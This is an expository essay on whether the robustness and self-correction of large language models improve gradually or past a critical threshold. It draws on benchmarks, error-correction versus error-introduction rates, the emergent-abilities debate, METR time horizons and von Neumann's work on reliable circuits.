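# Whether AI Reasoning Becomes Robust Gradually or Through a Threshold

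## Robustness, self-correction and three meanings of a threshold

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now solve difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science, but they are less dependable than their best results suggest. A model that solves a hard problem may fail an easier one because of its wording, lose track of a long task, or repeat a wrong answer when asked to check it. Researchers disagree about whether these weaknesses diminish gradually as models improve or suddenly at some critical point.

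A school arithmetic problem shows the weakness. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 190. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

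That example does not show whether the two models could solve the problem without the remark. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote each problem in two versions of equal length, one with a distracting clause and one with a neutral clause that contained the same numbers. In 346 such pairs the model solved the neutral version and failed the distracting one, so neither the extra length nor the extra numbers can explain the failure. They then copied the model's internal states from one version to the other, layer by layer, and traced the failure to the stage where the model selects which operations to perform. All three models date from 2024 and lag well behind the best current systems, so the case illustrates a type of failure but is weak evidence of how often it happens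 today.

### Robustness

Robustness means giving the right answer across repeated runs and across changes to a problem that should not matter. Repeated runs are part of the definition because models usually generate words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Changes that should not matter include new names, different phrasing, an irrelevant detail, and new numbers, which alter the answer but not the method.

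Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic problems, and generated 50 versions of the set with new names and numbers. One small model, Gemma2-9B, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test built on school mathematics in Bangla, two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, also each lost about 20% in accuracy when the problems contained two irrelevant details.

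Such results are easy to overstate. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 models on the versions with new names and numbers and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The rewritten problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the harder arithmetic accounted for half of those eight cases. A fair test of robustness has to keep the difficulty of the problems the same.

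### Self-correction and its parts

Self-correction means finding and repairing one's own mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits it into detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty step and fixing it. In the kiwi problem, a model would have to detect that 185 is wrong, trace the error to the subtraction, and redo the sum without subtracting.

In practice, a model's ability to recognise its errors can differ from its ability to repair them. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and examined their wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired only 45 when the prompt told it to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised just 15 of 148 and still repaired 43. A model can repair more solutions than it recognises as wrong because it can solve a problem again and reach the right answer without noticing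 the original error.

Locating the mistake may be the hardest part of self-correction. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), the researchers told a model where its reasoning had first gone wrong. On a word-sorting task, this raised accuracy on initially wrong attempts by 23.53 points, compared with 11.76 points when they pointed to a random step. When Li had the models locate the mistake themselves, GPT-3.5 repaired 26 solutions instead of 45. Both results fit the idea that models benefit from knowing the true location and can be misled by a bad guess, though neither study included anything close to a current frontier model.

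Self-correction can be intrinsic or rely on outside feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the model receives only the question, its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider. Outside feedback adds information such as a failed software test, a calculator's output or a hint from a person. With this feedback, the model doesn't have to detect the error itself, and often has much less to do to locate it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, but found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced successful self-correction in general tasks.

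Models can fail to correct their errors even when given good feedback. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models must operate software tools under many constraints, gave models detailed reports of their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of them and OpenAI's o3 only 18.57%. These figures measure correction with feedback, not intrinsic self-correction, and comparing one model's score with feedback to another's without it would unfairly favor the first.

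### Counting corrections and new errors

A model that reconsiders its answers can also spoil the good ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and then revises everything:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong at first (20) | 6 | 14 |

The error-correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that a round of revision makes right, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The error-introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that the round makes wrong, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Ten answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy rose by two points. The round may also have replaced some of the other 14 wrong answers with different wrong answers, which does not count as correction.

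The two names come from Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, published in April 2026. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, independently defined the same quantities as correction and corruption rates, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses recovery and harm. Whatever the vocabulary, if Acc is the accuracy before revision,

change in accuracy = (1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR.

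Whether revision helps depends on the starting accuracy. If the model had begun with 95 right answers, then at the same two rates it would correct 1.5 answers on average and spoil 4.75, so revision would do harm. Revision helps only when ECR/EIR exceeds Acc/(1 − Acc), which is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. In the example, ECR/EIR is 6.

In Zhang's counts, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had started at about 17%. The 70B model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because almost nine in ten of its answers were right to begin with. The tasks differ, so these results can't be used to rank the models, but they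 show that a net change in accuracy reveals little about a model's ability to correct its errors.

Published results often give only the net change in accuracy. In one case, GPT-4's score fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after it reviewed its own work. Reitich points out that the model may have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none of its nine errors, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine. Its ECR could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

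A model's ECR also varies from task to task. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and the more forceful demands to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Both rates therefore depend on the model, the set of problems and how the model is asked to revise its answers.

### The axes of improvement

A claim that models improve gradually or suddenly has to specify the horizontal axis, and the literature uses several. One is scale, the size of a model or the computation used to train it, usually plotted logarithmically so that equal distances represent equal multiples. Another is the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. A third is thinking time, the amount of text a model generates before it commits to an answer.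 A single finished model can be measured at many points along this axis. Release date is the least controlled axis, because a new model usually differs from the last one in all of these respects.

The same progress can look gradual when plotted against training computation and abrupt when plotted against time. If accuracy rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in computation, it forms a straight line against the logarithm of computation. If a developer then releases two models three months apart, the second trained with a hundred times the computation of the first, accuracy jumps 20 points on a chart by release date. The developer has increased computation faster, but the relation between computation and accuracy has not changed.

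Conversely, if a skill appears abruptly halfway through a training run, a chart of finished models may not show the sudden change.

### What "sharp" can mean

People who predict a sharp change may mean different things. One is a jump, in which the measured quantity goes from one value to another without passing through the values in between. Another is a steep continuous rise, in which the quantity passes through those values quickly. A common example is the S-shaped logistic curve. With steepness k, it climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4/k along the horizontal axis, so a large enough k can make the climb arbitrarily short while the curve remains continuous.

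With few measurements, a steep rise looks the same as a sudden jump. For example, if each model in a study is ten times larger than the one before, the study can't distinguish a jump from a rise spread over a single doubling of size. Researchers can check by training models of intermediate size and seeing whether they get intermediate scores. Much of the debate over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale, is about this question and the choice of score.

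A threshold can also be a critical value, a point on a smooth curve beyond which the consequences change in kind. For example, the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic may rise smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1, but the outbreak dies out below 1 and grows above it.

The break-even rule for revision works the same way. For a model with 80% accuracy, ECR/EIR might drift from 3.9 to 4.1 over successive versions. A chart of the ratio would show nothing unusual, although a round of revision lowers accuracy when the ratio is below 4 and raises it above that. The gain just above 4 is also tiny, so even a chart of accuracy would barely show it. Finer measurement can settle whether a change is a jump, but it is of limited use here, where we need an explanation of why that particular value should matter.

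### The time horizon

Most of the tests above involve short questions. The usual measure for longer work is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

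METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For some tasks it has no reliable human times and falls back on estimates.) An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that lets it act over many steps, then makes six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. Finally METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

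P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β the steepness of the curve and h the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. For a hypothetical agent with an h of two hours and a β of 1, using natural logarithms, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + t/h). This gives 80% success on half-hour tasks, so the agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and 20% success on eight-hour tasks. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen.

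The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show a lack of robustness across runs; consistent failure looks more like a missing ability. METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

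A more basic limitation for studying self-correction is that the horizon records only whether the agent finished the task. An agent that makes no mistakes gets the same score as one that makes five and recovers from all of them, so a lengthening horizon could reflect fewer mistakes, better recovery, or both.

### Three views and where they part

On the gradual view, errors of every kind shrink smoothly as models improve, and apparent jumps come largely from how researchers measure. On the threshold view, models eventually repair mistakes faster than they make new ones, and from then on the length of a task matters much less. On the third view, larger models make errors less often, and so go wrong later in a long task, but they recover from errors no better than smaller models do.

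If the threshold is a critical value, the first two views can fit all the same measured curves. Both predict a smooth rise in ECR relative to EIR, but they differ over whether anything changes in kind once the ratio passes break-even. On the third view, that rise is itself in doubt, so the most direct evidence would be whether ECR grows with scale or models only make fewer errors. Growth in ECR may not be enough to support the threshold view, because the break-even ratio rises with accuracy. At 99% accuracy, ECR has to be more than 99 times EIR before another round of revision improves the results. The views also suggest different answers to whether self-correction emerges abruptly or gradually during training, and whether robustness keeps pace with accuracy. People overlook their own mistakes too, so it matters how they would do on the same tasks under the same conditions.

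## The view that improvement is gradual and jumps come from the measure

The gradual view developed largely in response to the claim that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small and somewhat larger models failed equally badly at a task, but a still larger one did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

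One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Sums with four or five digits required a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters.

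Other examples are closer to reasoning and self-correction. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers only at around 100 billion parameters. In another study, models proposed an answer and then estimated the chance that it was right. This worked better than the standard ways of gauging a model's confidence only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested. If the ability to check one's own work appears only at large scale, then poor self-checking in one model is weak evidence about how well the next will do it.

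A flat line of scores can be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be to blame. Google later beat chance with the same general kind of architecture by training a much larger model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. But Wei and colleagues acknowledged that size is not the only factor. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where models more than twice as large had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data.

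### How scoring can make a smooth rise look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a word, part of a word or a digit. Many tests give credit only if every token is right. On such a test, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that gets every digit wrong.

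Their argument starts from an established regularity. As models grow, their average error in predicting the next token, known as the loss, tends to fall smoothly along a power law. For a model with N parameters,

loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative,

and the chance p of getting a single token right is exp(−loss). If an answer has n tokens and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is pⁿ.

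Suppose, for illustration, that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. For a five-digit answer, the formulas give:

| Relative model size | Chance of getting a digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

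The first two models both score near zero when only complete answers count, although the second gets more than twice as many digits right. On a 100-question test, the second model would have about an even chance of scoring zero. A chart of complete answers would therefore show a flat line followed by a steep but continuous climb, while a chart of wrong digits would show steady progress from the start. With longer answers, the climb comes at larger model sizes, which fits the GPT-3 results for three-digit and five-digit sums.

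Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They noted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and they found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still considered this an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option and doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

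Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has an abrupt threshold. The model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. With two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the right one goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which for a two-way question is the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, improves only slightly, from 0.260 to 0.240. If many questions in a test cross the threshold at about the same model size, the average mark jumps even though the probabilities have risen gradually.

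### What happened when researchers changed the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same answers in two ways. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for results of four or five digits. When they counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

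They then kept the strict scoring and added more test questions. Even the smallest models now scored above chance, so the zeros in earlier work were partly due to tests too small to detect rare successes. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as pⁿ predicts.

For other models they had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had hand-labelled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a metric that many tasks use will appear in many findings of any kind. The more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly under multiple-choice scoring, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

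They also produced jumps on purpose by changing the measure in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. One experiment used small networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the skill seemed to appear abruptly as the networks grew. They got a similar result by asking a model to classify several handwritten characters and giving credit only if it got them all right.

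These experiments are strong evidence that scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and that it did so in some prominent examples. They don't show that every jump has this origin. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and they admit that errors in successive tokens are not really independent. Their re-scoring also left out the two examples closest to self-correction, which were the benefit of writing out steps and the models' estimates of their own accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since some sharp changes during training remain when measured continuously.

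### Small errors over many steps

The same formula applies to long tasks if n counts steps of work instead of tokens. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, the success rate is about 0.003% when p is 0.90, 37% when p is 0.99, and 90% when p is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point on each step can therefore turn a model that usually fails the task into one that usually completes it.

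The task length at which the model succeeds half the time follows from setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.999, the length rises to about 693 steps. When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it about ten times longer. Small, steady gains on short tasks can therefore produce large gains on long ones.

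On the gradual view, better self-correction is another way of raising p and involves no special threshold. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, immediately repairs a fraction of those mistakes, and never adds new ones. If it repairs none, its 50% length is 69 steps. If it repairs half, p is 0.995 and the length is 138. If it repairs nine in ten, the length is 693. The length grows without limit as the fraction repaired approaches 1, but it does not jump at any particular repair rate.

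The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, drawing on his experience at Tesla, calls this kind of progress the "march of nines". According to Wisdom Project's *Andrej Karpathy X Dwarkesh Patel*, a newsletter summary of his October 2025 interview, each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), another summary of the interview, connects the idea to self-driving cars, which took a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to a product.

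Under Karpathy's rule, each nine takes the same amount of work, and by the formula for the 50% length, each nine makes the manageable task about ten times longer. If both hold, steady work produces exponential growth in task length. The gradual view therefore predicts a time horizon that keeps doubling at a regular pace, so such doubling would not by itself be a sign that models had crossed a threshold.

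Karpathy's rule is a lesson from engineering, though, not a measured law. The power law behind the first table implies much slower progress. The loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size, so cutting it to a tenth takes a model about 2,100 times larger, and the next nine takes another 2,100-fold increase. Progress is smooth in both accounts, but under Karpathy's rule each nine takes the same amount of work, while under the power law the required model soon becomes impractically large. The gradual view alone therefore doesn't establish how quickly models will become reliable.

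### A collapse on harder puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) report some of the most striking evidence of sudden failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

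"The Illusion of Thinking" tested several models designed to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero beyond a size that differed between models. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. On the hardest puzzles, Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and did not recover in the rest of its reasoning.

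This collapse is not the kind of jump that Wei and colleagues described. The horizontal axis is the size of the puzzle, while the model stays the same. To see what happens as models improve, one has to hold the puzzle fixed and vary the model. The compounding formula shows how different the two charts can look:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 0.99 per move | Success at 0.999 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
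| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

A sharp drop in success as the puzzle gets harder is compatible with entirely gradual improvement. In both columns, success collapses over a few disks. But if a model's accuracy per move rises smoothly from 0.99 to 0.999, its success on nine disks also rises smoothly, from 0.6% to 60%, and the collapse comes about three disks later.

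The formula only roughly describes what the models did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy, but failed an 11-move version of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river with rules on who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare in the training data. In Tower of Hanoi, the model also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. A fixed success rate per move can't produce either result, and measured failure curves on other long tasks also depart from pⁿ.

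In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) disputed that the collapse showed a failure of reasoning, pointing out that writing out the moves for large stacks takes a lot of text. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, but in an informal replication one model wrote that it understood the pattern and would stop to keep the answer short. The scoring program counted such an answer as a failure.

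Lawsen also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, so even a perfect model would have scored zero on them. He then asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

Shojaee and colleagues answered these objections in a later version of their paper. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and most of the collapse remained. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around the 40th of 255 moves, long before a model would run out of space. On River Crossing, models mostly failed from three pairs onward, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

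They also set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable token, which removes randomness from its answers, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles before failing at nine. So unlucky sampling was not the main cause. But the test doesn't rule out compounding errors, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still make a wrong move.

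The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but the one about output limits explains little of the failure on smaller puzzles. Lawsen's program test is harder to interpret. It shows that models know the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had already given models the method in the prompt and seen them fail at roughly the same sizes. Both results suggest that the models struggled to carry out a known procedure over many moves. That is a real weakness in robustness, but the models date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current systems.

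### When the whole task has to work

A jump that disappears when a model's answers are re-scored can still matter to the people who use the model. A computer program with one wrong character may not run, and an accountant can't file a tax return that is 99% correct. For such work the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and a model can suddenly become useful even if its accuracy per step has improved at the same pace for years.

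*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against treating smooth metrics as reassurance. Developers often learn what a model can do by releasing it and watching how people use it, which depends on whether the model finishes useful tasks. A smooth measure may also be easy to find only in hindsight. After a model has learned to add, researchers know to count correct digits, but for an ability that no model yet has, they may not know what partial progress looks like.

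A defender of the gradual view can reply that a smooth measure at least helps researchers anticipate the jumps. If they know how p is rising and how many steps a task has, they can calculate roughly when models will start to complete it. This works well for addition, where the steps are obvious and similar. The calculation is much harder for a software project, where some steps are trivial, one may be decisive, and a mistake in the first hour can spoil work done in the fifth. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem in 2022, when they could see the loss improving in small models but could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

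Users' own standards can then turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Suppose many firms would give a model a 100-step job only if it succeeded at least 80% of the time, which requires a success rate of about 99.78% per step. If the model's per-step rate rose from 99.7% to 99.8%, it would finish the job 82% of the time instead of 74%, and those firms could go from giving it none of the work to giving it all of it.

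## The view that a threshold lies where correction outpaces new errors

The calculation behind the gradual view assumed that corrections never introduce errors. The threshold view weighs the wrong answers that revision corrects against the right answers it makes wrong. In its strongest form, the view holds that past a threshold in this balance, a system can work through a task of almost any length.

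### The break-even point

The break-even rule, ECR/EIR > a/(1 − a) for a model with accuracy a, covers a single round of revision. To follow a model over several rounds, it helps to write its accuracy after one round as

a(1 − EIR) + (1 − a)ECR.

If the two rates stay the same, the formula applies again to the new accuracy, and so on for every further round. Accuracy settles where gains and losses cancel. Setting the new accuracy equal to the old one gives

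final accuracy = ECR/(ECR + EIR).

The starting accuracy does not affect the accuracy the model eventually reaches. It determines only the initial distance from that level, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ECR − EIR.

Take a model that starts at 90% and has an ECR of 20%. It breaks even at an EIR of 2.2%:

| EIR | After one round | After five rounds | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
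| 5% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| 3% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 91.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |

An EIR of 5% lowers accuracy towards 80%, while an EIR of 1% raises it towards 95%. The break-even point between them is a critical value, because revision goes from harmful to helpful there, but the final accuracy in the last column changes smoothly through it.

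With the same ECR and an EIR of 5%, a model that starts at 70% would rise towards the same 80%. It therefore makes little sense to say that a model has crossed this threshold without naming the task.

The gains from revision also shrink as accuracy rises. In the last row of the table, ECR is 20 times EIR, well above the ratio of 9 that a model needs to improve at 90% accuracy. At 95.2% accuracy, the required ratio is 20, so the gains stop. To level off at 99.9%, a model with an ECR of 20% could spoil only about one in 5,000 right answers per round.

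### Which models gained from revision

Liu and Meng tested the break-even rule on seven models and three sets of questions: the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the harder ones of MATH, and the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning. They describe self-correction as a feedback loop in which the same model produces the answers and checks them.

OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points from repeated revision. Claude Opus 4.6, with an EIR of about 0.2%, gained 0.6 points, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and several others lost accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives the total as seven models but counts three that held steady or gained and five that lost.) The models that avoided a loss were the ones with an EIR below 0.5%.

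That boundary can't be the same for every model, because the break-even EIR depends on accuracy and ECR. A model with 95% accuracy and an ECR of 10% breaks even at an EIR of 0.53%, which is close to what Liu and Meng found. At 60% accuracy and the same ECR, the break-even EIR is 6.7%. Their boundary probably reflects models that were already accurate and repaired few of their errors. The clean split may also be partly luck, since there were so few models.

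In their most informative experiment, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it. This cut its EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. An EIR of 2% can remove at most two points in a round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The same prompt made almost no difference to models whose EIR was already very low, which is good evidence that the loss came from revisions that made correct answers wrong.

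A model can also reach an EIR of zero by never changing its answers, but then its ECR is zero too. GPT-4o-mini, which gained 0.2 points, is not far from this. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that better prompts can stop revision from doing harm, but that real gains require a higher ECR, which probably has to come from training. They also tried a rule that stops revising when the model seems confident. The rule prevented further harm, but asking the model for its confidence itself lowered the score by 3.8 points.

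*CyberCorrect* (2026) draws on control engineering to propose other remedies: classifying each error by type, tracking answers that flip back and forth, and undoing revisions that make an answer worse. But without outside feedback, the system has to determine which version was better, and a model that could do this reliably would have made few answers worse.

### Predicting later rounds from the first

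The formula for final accuracy assumes that both rates stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula using other terms and tested it. They measured a model's starting accuracy and its two rates in a single round, used the formula to predict its accuracy over five rounds, and then ran all five. They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets, but ran only some of the 64 combinations.

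Measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve and approached the predicted ceiling without passing it. The researchers then supplied Llama3-8B's initial answers themselves, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them correct. The model ended at the same accuracy each time.

Yang and colleagues found that a poor prompt lowered the ceiling on accuracy. When they asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about its GSM8K answers, its accuracy fell round by round towards a level below its starting point. They also simulated a perfect checker that stopped revision as soon as an answer was right, which set EIR to zero. Accuracy then rose towards 100%, as the formula predicts. They conclude from these results that intrinsic self-correction has little room to improve and that outside feedback is more promising.

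However, their set-up made constant rates more likely. In each round the model received only the question and its latest answer, so the fifth round was much like the first. They left tasks with many dependent steps for later work, and their models were small or are now old.

In other experiments, ECR does not stay constant. In Li's tests of repeated revision, GPT-3.5 and Claude were still fixing errors in the third round, and had by then fixed 68% and 61% of them respectively. DeepSeek fixed about 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped. At a constant rate of 20% per round, it would have fixed 49% by the third, though it had made only about 30 errors. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, whether GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered when repairing their own programs depended overwhelmingly on the task.

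A single ECR can therefore average over errors that a model fixes easily and errors that it never fixes. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy with an EIR of zero, and an ECR of 20% in the first round raises its accuracy to 92%. If every error has the same chance of repair, accuracy eventually reaches 100%. If the model instead repairs half its errors 40% of the time and never repairs the other half, the first-round result is the same, but accuracy can't rise above 95%.

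*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) uses this distinction to model systems that check answers automatically and learn from the ones they reject. Each round removes a fixed share of the detectable errors, but the blind ones remain unless the learning happens to carry over to them. If the system also trains on wrong answers that its checker has accepted, it reinforces the blind errors. Such a system can improve overall in every early round and still stall well short of full accuracy.

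### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

The questions in these tests are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. In a long task, an early mistake can lead to others, which supports the threshold view more strongly than the break-even rule does.

Suppose each uncorrected mistake causes an average of 0.10 further mistakes per step, and the model has a 0.08 chance of correcting it in that step. The number of uncorrected mistakes then grows by about 2% per step, and after 100 steps there are seven times as many. If the chance of correction is 0.12, the number shrinks by about 2% per step, and after 100 steps only 13% remain. New mistakes will still arise from other causes, but if they arise at 0.01 per step, the average number of uncorrected mistakes levels off at 0.5, however long the task lasts.

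This threshold is a critical value like the one in an epidemic. The repair rate can rise smoothly from 0.08 to 0.12, but mistakes pile up below the critical value and stay under control above it. Forecasts of unbounded time horizons require something like the second case, in which the chance of ending with sound work stops falling as tasks get longer. To find out whether a model has reached it, researchers would have to measure how often one mistake leads to another and how soon the model repairs mistakes made many steps earlier, neither of which is measured by the tests on separate questions.

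### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computer science has a proven case in which a small improvement in components makes computations of any length possible. The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every component sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it could, because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components. He published his answer in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

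If a signal that is either 0 or 1 passes through a chain of components that each flip it 1% of the time, it is wrong 43% of the time after 100 components. With a longer chain, it becomes no better than a coin toss. To prevent this, von Neumann proposed carrying several copies of the signal and regularly restoring them with majority gates, each of which takes three copies and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

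If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gate itself also fails with some probability ε and then outputs the opposite value. The chance that its output is wrong is therefore

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Repeating this calculation gives the error rate over a long chain of majority gates. With ε at 1%, the error rate settles at about 1%, however many stages follow. With ε at 10% it settles at about 15%, and at 16% it settles at 38%. Once ε reaches one in six, the error rate drifts to 50% and the information is lost. The long-run error rises continuously with ε, though very steeply, until it reaches 50% at this critical value. However, some trace of the original signal survives an arbitrarily long chain only if ε is below that value.

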